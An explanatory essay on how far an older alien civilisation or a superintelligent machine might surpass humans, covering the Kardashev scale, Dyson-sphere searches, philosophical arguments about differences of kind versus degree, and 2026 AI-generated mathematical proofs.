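In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, Charles Lineweaver (2001) estimated that Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are on average 6.4 billion years old, which is 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and that 74 ± 9% of them are older than Earth. He combined the history of star formation with the relative chance that a star has an Earth-like planet, which depends on how much of the star is made of elements heavier than helium. Stars have gradually produced these elements since the big bang. A star born with too little of them has no material for rocky planets. A star with a lot is more likely to have a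 giant planet in a very close orbit, and Lineweaver assumed that such a giant would have destroyed any Earth-like planet as it moved inward.

Lineweaver had data on only 32 stars with close-in giant planets, and he had to assume that the chance of forming an Earth rises in proportion to the heavy elements available. But in a later model, most such planets are also much older than Earth. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives average ages in the local universe of 7 ± 1 billion years for rocky planets around roughly Sun-like stars and 8 ± 1 billion years for those around small, dim stars called M dwarfs.

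An older planet does not necessarily have an older civilisation. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a species with radio telescopes, and nobody knows whether that is fast or slow. If ten billion years is typical, we are among the first, and there may be nobody ahead of us. Lineweaver listed several assumptions required to apply his figures to the ages of life, including that life lasts a long time once it has begun. Applying them to civilisations would require that civilisations last a long time too.

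If we ignore these problems, the average lead is 1.8 billion years, which is 1,800 times Shermer's figure. In Scientific American's *Advanced Extraterrestrials as an Approximation to God*, the astronomer Avi Loeb imagines a civilisation that has done science for billions of years, and says its members would seem a "pretty good approximation to God". But he also writes that cave people who found a mobile phone would at first take it for a shiny rock, which suggests that advanced technology may not seem godlike at first.

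### Would they still be biological?

The historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003 that very old civilisations may consist mainly of machines. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* reproduces his premise, the "Intelligence Principle", which holds that knowledge and intelligence drive cultural evolution and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". If a culture can improve machines further than brains, machines will eventually become its main form of intelligence.

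The longer quotation in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) shows that Dick thought this conclusion applies only if extraterrestrials are a natural outcome of cosmic evolution and the reasoning of the Fermi paradox is flawed. The paradox holds that if extraterrestrials existed, we should have seen some sign of them by now.

The Intelligence Principle generalises from one species, and some societies might decide not to build their own successors. But they would have to keep to that decision for a million years, whereas an irreversible change to machines would only have to happen once. Dick's conclusion is therefore plausible for very old civilisations, though far from certain. If he is right, the visitors could be ahead of us in mental ability as well as technology, and the comparison with *Homo erectus* would be fairer than it is on Shermer's own premises.

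Machine civilisations might also want different things. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that becoming postbiological removes most biological motives, so an advanced civilisation would not necessarily expand as living things tend to. This matters because the usual ranking of such civilisations assumes that they use more and more energy.

### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted alien civilisations into three types by their energy consumption, while trying to estimate how powerful a radio transmitter they could build. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, traces how the definitions changed. Kardashev's Type I was a civilisation at about the level of Earth at the time. Later writers redefined it as one that uses as much power as its planet receives from its star. The American astronomer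 Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale, on which each type uses ten billion times as much power as the one before.

| Type | Kardashev's figure | Sagan's scale |
|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10^12 W (humanity in 1964) | 10^16 W |
| II | 4 × 10^26 W (the Sun's output) | 10^26 W |
| III | 4 × 10^37 W (100 billion Suns) | 10^36 W |

The formula for Sagan's scale is

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is the civilisation's power use in watts. Humanity used an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 W in 2025. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so K = 7.28 / 10, or about 0.73.

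Humanity is at about 0.73 on the scale, but each step of 0.1 is a tenfold increase in power, so humanity would have to use about 530 times as much power as it does now to reach Type I.

The scale also measures only power, which is one of the resources a civilisation uses, and not what the civilisation achieves. According to Gurses, the energy needed for a single computer logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950. This is one of the largest technological improvements in history, but it doesn't raise K. Humanity moved only from 0.66 in 1964, by Kardashev's estimate, to 0.73 in 2025.

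The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from ordinary objects down through genes, molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time. He noted that working at larger scales takes huge amounts of energy, while working at smaller ones had needed less. A civilisation could therefore be far ahead of us on Barrow's scale and close to us on Kardashev's energy scale.

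### Why a million years of growth is impossible

Energy use that grows by 1% a year doubles about every 70 years. The number of years it takes to rise from P1 to P2 is

t = ln(P2 / P1) / ln(1.01)

The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^26 W, roughly 20 trillion times what humanity uses now. If humanity's energy use grew by 1% a year, it would reach that level in about 3,100 years and Kardashev's figure for a galaxy about 2,550 years later. The galaxy's exact brightness matters little, since the second step would still take about 2,400 years if the galaxy shone like only 25 billion Suns. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) reports that Kardashev did the same calculation from humanity's lower energy use in 1964 and got 3,200 years to reach the Sun's output and 5,800 to reach the galaxy's.

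The second step is impossible in 2,550 years, because light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Even a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light could reach only the stars within 2,550 light-years in that time, an area of about a quarter of one per cent of the galaxy's disc. Growth would have to slow long before Type III, however good the technology was.

A civilisation that stayed on its planet would have to stop increasing its energy use much sooner, because all the energy it used would end up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) estimates that the planet would become too hot beyond about K = 1. Humanity would reach that limit in about 630 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. Moving industry into space would raise the limit.

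Over a million years, growth of 1% a year would multiply energy use by a number with more than 4,300 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80. A civilisation that took a million years to go from our energy use to that of a whole galaxy would have grown by an average of less than 0.006% a year. A million-year lead therefore can't mean a million years of growth at the rate we are used to, so we can't estimate the visitors' power by extrapolating from our recent progress. Shermer extrapolates this way when he cites forecasts that computing power will soon appear "nearly infinite" and asks readers to do the same for a million years.

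### Technological maturity

Knowledge might also stop growing. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a civilisation as technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. This definition depends on there being such a maximum, which the laws of physics make likely.

If there is a limit to how advanced technology can get, a longer lead eventually stops mattering. Suppose a civilisation needs 20,000 years of science to reach that limit. A million-year-old civilisation and a billion-year-old one would then have almost the same technology, though the older one might control more stars. Our gap with either would depend on how far we are from the limit, and we could learn very little about that from their ages.

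A civilisation might also level off well below the maximum. Further research could become too expensive, people might be satisfied with what they had, or disasters could repeatedly set them back. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) compares several possible futures for humanity's technology and finds only one in which energy use passes the Type I threshold. Nobody knows how probable each scenario is, but they show that a civilisation can have a long and plausible future without ever using the power of a star.

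This weakens Shermer's argument but doesn't defeat it. Even if technology levels off after a few thousand years, the result could still astonish us as much as a nuclear reactor would have astonished Archimedes. But the visitors' lead would be fixed, and with enough teaching we might catch up.

### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that used the power of a star would be hard to hide. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that it could surround the star with objects that collect its light. Astronomers now call this a Dyson sphere, although it would probably be a swarm of separate satellites. The energy would end up as heat, which the swarm would have to radiate away as infrared light. To distant astronomers, the star would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. The heat would also distinguish the builders from an omnipotent being, because it would show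 that they needed fuel and obeyed the laws of thermodynamics.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) looked for civilisations that had done this throughout a galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) checked about 100,000 galaxies using data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. It found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat at the temperatures considered. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to allow for more than 50%, but these are probably natural galaxies in which dust absorbs starlight and glows in much the same way.

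Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, examined far fewer galaxies, 129, but much more closely. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared, and tested whether adding Dyson spheres improved the fit. Tests with artificial signals showed that they could detect swarms that collected as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. They could explain every galaxy's light without Dyson spheres. They conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that collect a quarter of their starlight. The limit is this high mainly because the sample is small. Even with a perfect detector, finding nothing in 129 galaxies would only rule out rates above about 2.3%.

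Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for Dyson spheres around individual stars in our own galaxy. Suazo and Zackrisson (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, studied about 270,000 stars within 100 parsecs (326 light-years) and found that at most about 2 in 100,000, or about five stars, could have a 90% complete Dyson sphere at roughly room temperature. Out to 5,000 parsecs the limit is much weaker, at 8 in 10,000, so more than 200,000 of the 290 million stars in the sample could have one.

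In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched five million stars for possible Dyson spheres. They compared the stars that WISE had detected at its longest wavelengths with 220,745 models of stars with partial Dyson spheres, and rejected stars with signs of dust, poor data or a nearby object that could confuse the measurements. Seven remained, all M dwarfs, and no known natural process easily explained their infrared light.

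Other astronomers soon suspected that the light came from galaxies far behind the stars. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reports radio sources close to three of the seven stars. M dwarfs like these rarely give off steady radio waves that we can detect. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), a study of nine candidates, found significant contamination in two, weaker signs of it in five, and no obvious contamination in the other two, D and I.

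Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidate D and another candidate, E, with the James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper images than WISE. In both cases the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy that happens to lie almost exactly behind the star. Zackrisson and colleagues think similar galaxies could explain all the candidates.

They also identify a mistake in the original estimate of how often this would happen. Suazo and colleagues calculated the chance of such an alignment only for the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light, so the calculation should have covered all five million stars.

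The searches make it unlikely that civilisations using most of their galaxies' starlight are common nearby, at least if they release the energy as warm infrared light. Griffith and colleagues describe the astrophysicist Michael Hart's argument that a spacefaring species would fill its galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. If Hart is right, the lack of waste heat suggests that spacefaring species are rare. But if old civilisations level off or see no reason to expand, many could exist that the surveys would have missed. A million complete Dyson spheres around Sun-like stars would absorb only about 0.001% of the light of a galaxy as bright as 100 billion Suns, thousands of times less than Curtis and colleagues could detect.

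## Whether a more capable mind would differ in kind or only in degree

A visitor from an older civilisation might be ahead of us only in knowledge and equipment, in which case teaching and tools would eventually close the gap. If the visitor also had a better mind than ours, part of the gap would remain, as it would with a better artificial mind. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind would only do what ours does faster and with fewer mistakes, or would have abilities we lack altogether. In the second case, its best ideas would be as far beyond us as algebra is beyond a chimpanzee.

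### Adler's distinctions

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler worked out a vocabulary for this dispute in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), a book about how humans differ from other animals. Two things differ in degree if one has more of something that both have, such as weight, and a third thing could always fall between them. Two things differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks altogether, so that no case in between is possible. For example, every whole number is either even or odd.

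Adler then asked what explains a difference in kind. Sometimes a quantity rises smoothly until it passes a threshold, and something new appears. At sea level, for example, water is a liquid at 99°C and a gas at 101°C. Adler called such a difference "superficial" because a difference in degree underlies it. That word is misleading because the effects can be enormous, so "threshold difference" is a clearer name. A radical difference in kind has no such explanation, because one party has a factor that the other entirely lacks, as humans would if they had immaterial souls and animals did not.

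He also warned that a difference in degree can look like a difference in kind when the cases in between have disappeared. This matters when comparing humans with chimpanzees, because *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and every other species between us and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are extinct.

How a gap between two minds could be closed depends on what explains it. If the minds are separated by a threshold in some underlying quantity, such as brain tissue or memory, the weaker one could reach the threshold by gaining more of that quantity. No increase would be enough if the difference is radical, meaning that it doesn't result from a difference in quantity.

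### Humans and other apes

The gap between apes and humans is the best test case because it is the only very large gap in mental ability where researchers can study the minds on both sides. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference is "one of degree and not of kind". He found memory, curiosity, imitation and some reasoning in other animals, and thought natural selection could have built the human mind from these in small steps. He added that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate animals fill it.

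The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli rejected the view that human and animal minds differ only in degree in "Darwin's Mistake" (2008). They accepted that humans evolved from apes, but argued that only humans can reason about relations between relations. In one test of this ability, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. BB is correct because its two shapes match each other, as they do in AA, even though the pairs have no shape in common.

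Some animals had seemed to pass similar tests with larger sets of pictures, but Penn and his colleagues suspected that they were only noticing how varied the pictures looked. On the measure of variety that experimenters use, sixteen identical icons score 0 and sixteen different ones score 4, an easy contrast to see. Two different icons score only 1, and the performance of pigeons and baboons dropped sharply when experimenters cut the sets to two icons. Penn and his colleagues thought the same missing ability explained why nonhuman animals show no firm evidence of grammar, analogy, or ideas about hidden causes and other minds.

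Later experiments weakened the claim that animals lack this ability altogether. Some baboons learned the two-icon version after many thousands of trials, and in 2015 two hooded crows chose the right pairs without any training on relations. Still, no crow or ape has learned algebra. A threshold would explain both facts, since an animal might have some of the ability but be unable to apply it repeatedly to its own results, as algebra requires.

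A threshold also fits the biology. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but is made of the same kinds of cells, and the two lineages separated only about six to eight million years ago. Adler thought humans differ in kind from other animals because only humans have a language of statements and concepts. He left it to engineers to find out whether the difference was radical. He thought that if they built a machine that could converse like a person, it would show that conversation needs nothing immaterial. People can still argue about whether today's chatbots meet his standard, but the chatbots make it much harder to defend the claim that the difference is radical.

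Darwin and his critics also disagree less than they seem to once someone specifies the task. Humans and chimpanzees differ in degree at getting termites out of a mound with a stick, but a chimpanzee could never prove that there is no largest prime number.

### Could there be another threshold?

If a threefold increase in brain size, along with some rewiring, took apes from fishing for termites to building nuclear reactors, another change of the same size might produce another leap. There is no sign that the human brain is the best possible. Its size is constrained by the birth canal and by its energy use, which is already about a fifth of the body's total at rest.

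Humans were probably clever enough for civilisation long before they had the population, climate or accumulated knowledge it needed, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming only about 12,000. These dates don't fit well with some people's further argument that humans are probably only just clever enough for civilisation, because any cleverer ancestors would have built one sooner.

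The larger problem is that the extrapolation rests on one case. Water turns to steam at 100°C, but we can't infer from that whether further heating will cause another such change. At 200°C there is only hotter steam, while at much higher temperatures the steam becomes plasma. A more capable mind could likewise differ from ours only in degree, like hotter steam, or in kind, like plasma.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued in a 2008 essay that the differences between humans are tiny compared with those between possible minds, because all humans share one brain design. People usually picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky redrew it with a mouse and a chimpanzee far to the left, the idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, and a great deal of empty space to the right.

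This corrects a real bias, but the scale has no units, and the distances on it depend on the task. Nearly all humans are close together in their ability to learn to talk, with the chimpanzee far behind, but only Einstein scores above zero if the task is discovering general relativity. Anyone who draws the scale must first choose which tasks count most, so the drawing can't show how much room there is above Einstein.

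In a 1989 paper, the British philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of that theory. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to things that we can. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We have access to consciousness only through introspection and to the brain only through perception, and he thought we couldn't form the concept that links them from either source. In his view, the link would still be natural, and a different sort of mind might understand it easily.

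Physicists have formed concepts of things that nobody perceives, such as electrons, which seems to count against McGinn. He answered that they did so by extending concepts drawn from perception, and that nothing in the brain's observable behaviour would ever lead them to consciousness in that way. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals, arguing that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons because it can't understand questions about them, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. He is right about this difference, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. McGinn's case remains possible but unproven, and a few more centuries of failure wouldn't prove it, since hard problems that we can solve may also take that long.

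### Golem XIV

*Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is a detailed fictional portrayal of a mind beyond another threshold. The American military builds a series of ever more capable computers to plan its wars. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy, so its owners lend it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists. Golem has to narrow its mind to speak to people, and a still more capable machine, Honest Annie, doesn't try to speak to them.

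In its last lecture, Golem describes intelligence as a series of levels with "zones of silence" between them. A mind at one level can't see what the next is like. To get there, it has to rebuild itself, which it may not survive, and it loses contact with those it leaves behind. Golem later stops talking, and the humans who knew it can't tell whether it has moved up a level, broken down or decided to have nothing more to do with them.

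These are threshold differences in Adler's sense, one above another, and none is supernatural. Lem also noticed a problem of evidence that the philosophical arguments tend to miss. If a mind crossed such a threshold, people below it might observe only silence, which is also what they would observe if the machine had failed. The novel can't show that the higher levels exist, because Lem was human and Golem could explain only ideas that Lem understood.

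### The argument from universality

The British physicist David Deutsch argues that there are no such levels above us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he gives his fullest defense of universality, the claim that humans can in principle understand whatever can be understood. His argument has five steps.

1. A universal computer, of the sort that Alan Turing described in 1936, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time.
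2. Such a computer can also simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes.
3. A mind is a physical process, so no mind can compute anything that a universal computer can't.
4. A person with enough paper and time can follow any program by hand, so a person is universal in the same sense.
5. People can also create explanations, and this ability has no built-in limit on its subject matter.

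If all this is right, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with tools.

The first three steps are well supported. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains that nobody can strictly prove the second, since it is a claim about the physical world, but that current physics supports it. Even a machine that used every resource in the universe could not compute anything a Turing machine can't. It could only do a computation with fewer resources, as a quantum computer would when it factors large numbers.

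The fourth step is true but proves very little. Even a cheap programmable calculator would be universal if it had unlimited memory, and it understands nothing. A person can also follow a program without understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, without knowing any Chinese. A person could likewise carry out every step of a superior mind's thinking on paper and have no idea what it was about.

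The argument therefore depends on the fifth step. Deutsch defends it mainly by arguing that saying something in nature lies beyond human explanation is no better than saying it is magic. He also points to other systems that became universal through a small change. For example, tally marks and Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers, but ten digits can represent any whole number if their value depends on their position.

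Deutsch's example of numerals can also be used against him. The system can represent every whole number, but no finite string of its digits gives the exact value of the square root of two. Mathematicians needed new ideas for that, and further ones for complex numbers. Deutsch can answer that people did come up with those ideas. His critics can reply that this shows only that people could make those particular extensions, and that nobody would notice the absence of one that no human could conceive.

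Differences between people are also hard to reconcile with universality. Many adults would probably never learn quantum field theory, however good the teaching. Deutsch attributes such differences to people's ideas and interests, not to limits in their brains. This explanation is hard to test and doesn't fit well with severe intellectual disability. If the ability to understand instead comes in degrees, it seems possible for a mind to have more of it than any human does.

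### A hundred billion billion steps

Suppose universality is true and grasping some idea takes 10^20 simple steps. The table shows how long those steps would take if they all counted equally and the work could be divided perfectly.

| Who does the work | Steps per second | Time for 10^20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One person, without rest | 1 | 3.2 trillion years |
| Eight billion people, without rest | 8 × 10^9 | About 400 years |
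| A large supercomputer | 10^18 | 100 seconds |

The first figure is about 230 times the age of the universe, so one person could reach the idea in principle but never in practice. Because a capability, as defined earlier, includes a time limit, a difference only in degree can still produce a total gap on any task that a person has to finish before dying.

People can use the supercomputer to get the answer without doing the steps by hand, as a defender of universality would say. But to understand the answer, they need an explanation short enough to learn. The machine might have found one, just as people can explain why a gas has pressure without following every molecule. However, Deutsch's argument doesn't guarantee that a short explanation always exists, or that one short enough for a mind with a vast memory would be short enough for ours.

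An immortal chimpanzee with a patient tutor would still not learn algebra, so its problem isn't just lack of time. But the critics have yet to identify anything that an immortal human would be similarly unable to learn, and they may never be able to, since they would have to understand it well enough to describe it.

### Is "super" only a matter of equipment?

Another argument against a difference in kind, from 2026, is that "superintelligence" is a misleading word because the advantages listed under it are all equipment, such as faster processing, more memory and copies that share what they learn. A crane lifts more than a person, but it is still lifting. Of the three kinds of superintelligence Nick Bostrom distinguishes (faster, more numerous and better minds), only the last would remain in dispute. In this argument, intelligence is the ability to resolve conflicts and gaps in information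 under constraints, and there are eight ways to do this. The claim is that no others exist, so a mind that has all eight can only use them faster or more widely.

The weak point is the list of eight ways, which are very general, such as reinterpreting information or reallocating resources. A chimpanzee that gives up on one tree and moves to another has arguably reallocated its resources. If chimpanzees have most or all of the eight, then minds with the same list can differ as much as a chimpanzee and a physicist do. Otherwise, a defender of the list would have to explain why it was incomplete for every species before ours but is complete now.

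The argument also uses the word "equipment" too broadly. Nobody can give a person a larger working memory the way they can give them a calculator. Notes on paper help, but people can still only keep a few items in mind at once while they look for a connection. Until someone can extend the brain, these advantages are differences in mental ability, even if they are differences of degree.

Defenders of the argument accept that water becomes steam but reply that steam obeys the same physics, which is exactly Adler's threshold difference. They argue well against a radical difference between humans and machines, but Yudkowsky, McGinn and Lem never claimed there was one.

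According to this argument, any expert can eventually explain anything to a motivated learner, so a result that its discoverer couldn't explain to us even in principle would not be a product of superior intelligence. On this view, a mathematician whose proof nobody else can follow has simply failed to communicate it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematics is a good test case because people can establish that a result is correct without understanding it, and they did so long before modern AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a 200-terabyte proof that anyone who divides the whole numbers up to 7,825 into two groups must put three numbers with a² + b² = c² in the same group. The numbers up to 7,824 can be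 divided so that this doesn't happen, and there seems to be no known explanation for the difference beyond the computer search itself.

Some short theorems must have shortest proofs that are far too long to read. If a formula could give, for every theorem of a certain length, a limit on how long its shortest proof can be, a program could decide whether any statement of arithmetic has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so no such formula exists.

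But such proofs don't refute the claim that anyone who understands something can explain it, because the computer that searched through the cases had no explanation to give. A counterexample would be a mind that understood something but couldn't explain it.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI supplied a much richer set of cases on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

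Some of the work was wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen more. The error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected the other two. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

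He worried most about the majority of the results, which no computer had checked. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks each Lean proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. This is far more reliable than a tired referee, but a valid Lean proof can still fail to prove the paper's claim, because someone has to translate the claim into code first and can get it wrong. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the translations matched the original problems. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, did not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still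 thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so there may be two different proofs.

The kernel can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that new AI models found a number of them in Lean's checkers during 2026. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its reliability.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with an independently written statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several checkers, including Breitner's. It would now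 be surprising if the proof were wrong.

### From checking to understanding

Understanding a proof requires more than checking that each step follows. A mathematician must also know why the theorem is true, which ideas are essential to the proof, what would fail if an assumption changed, and where else the ideas might apply. The Riemann proof was verified within a day, but mathematicians had hardly begun to understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard from that week: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

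OpenAI's manuscripts had run into the same problem. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are too hard to compute. The proof has a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, and her first reactions appear in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. She describes a recursive construction as "some alien craziness" and says there is "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

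This sounds like Lem, but her complaints were mostly about the writing. The paper cited earlier work without saying why it applied and scattered essential claims across many pages. Astra, an AI model, put two of these claims together when she asked. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist. A human author can write an unreadable paper too, so this one's difficulty is poor evidence of a mind beyond ours.

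Nearly two months later, some of the results were still hard to understand. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) relays an interview with Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. One of OpenAI's proofs had simplified his research, but he doubted whether anyone understood the proof yet. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, thinks it matters to know why an answer is true as well as what it is.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so the machine's output doesn't qualify. Mathematicians have good reasons to want proofs like that. But as with the test of whether a result is a product of intelligence, the definition doesn't change the capability gap, because the machine's 17 million lines still establish something that nobody had managed to establish in 167 years.

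The Riemann proof then quickly became shorter. Someone who studied one line a minute during normal working hours would need about 140 years for the original. Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but he soon admitted that the length was a joke and that most of the code was probably unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in under eight months. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out that shorter code isn't necessarily easier to understand. Sernau's team also released a version of about 300,000 lines, designed to be more readable.

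Meanwhile, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had begun to turn the proof into ordinary mathematics, with help from three AI systems. His account ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete, but he could already set out the main argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A person can learn this idea, and a simple example shows why the two requirements conflict. A nonzero whole number that is divisible by a billion must be at least a billion.

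The mathematics in the proof also looks human. Caraiani regards the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it draws on structures that people had built. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, analyzed the proof by computer in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He reports that it seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to a chess program's deep search. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The proof links the primes to elliptic curves in a way that surprised people, and that link may be the kind of connection he described.

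So far, the evidence from mathematics favours a difference in degree. The gap looks like one in knowledge, which teaching can close, much as chess grandmasters have learned some of the concepts used by the program AlphaZero. But the evidence on the Riemann proof covers only a few weeks, and AI systems did much of the explaining. Two longer accounts of the proof (1,155 and 1,687 pages) also relied heavily on AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. Such accounts could leave out whatever the systems can't put into human terms, and readers might not notice.

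Even if people can learn every result, they may not be able to keep up with new ones. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which means explaining a result and finding the right proof for it. If each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results took one expert three months to digest, the October release would take 93 years of expert work. A few hundred mathematicians could do that in a few months. If a similar release came out every month, more than 1,100 of them would have to work on digestion full time.

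## How speed, numbers and better thinking could put machines ahead

The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may have got ahead of mathematicians because it worked faster, because many copies worked at once, or because it had better ideas. Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. One machine could have all three advantages, but each has its own weakness.

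### Speed

Bostrom's argument for speed begins with hardware. According to Shortform's summary of his book, he puts the top firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the speed of nerve signals at about 120 metres per second. Electronic signals travel at up to the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast. An ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times a neuron's top firing rate.

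Faster hardware wouldn't necessarily make a machine think millions of times faster than a person. People can recognise a face in about half a second. A neuron can fire at most a hundred times in that time, so the brain must need no more than about a hundred steps in a row. It manages with so few because billions of neurons work at the same time. A processor has far fewer parts working at once and may need a huge number of clock ticks to imitate one of the brain's steps. Finding out how fast a machine thinks therefore requires timing it on a task.

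If a machine could think at 100 times human speed, it would get through a year of human thought in 3.65 days and a forty-year career in under five months. If a reactor were going to fail in an hour, the machine could do more than four days' worth of thinking before the failure. But if it first had to learn physics that takes a person ten years to learn, it would be about five weeks too late.

A machine that thought a hundred times faster than a person would still have to wait for people and experiments. If a colleague took ten seconds to answer a question, the machine would have time for the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes of human thought. If a year-long research project involved nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for cells to grow, the machine could do the thinking in under three days, but the cells would still take three months, so the project would go less than four times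 as fast. Bostrom suggested that a very fast mind could avoid some delays by living in a virtual world or having a very small body, since small things can move quickly.

### Numbers

Training another engineer takes years, but anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system in minutes. How much the copies help depends on how much of the work they can share. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and the formula based on it is now called Amdahl's law:

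S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here *p* is the share of the work that can be divided, *n* is the number of workers, and *S* is how many times faster they finish than one worker would. If one worker takes one unit of time, the part that can't be divided takes 1 − *p*, however many workers there are. The rest takes *p* / *n*. The law assumes that dividing the work adds no time.

| Share of the work that can be divided | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
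|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

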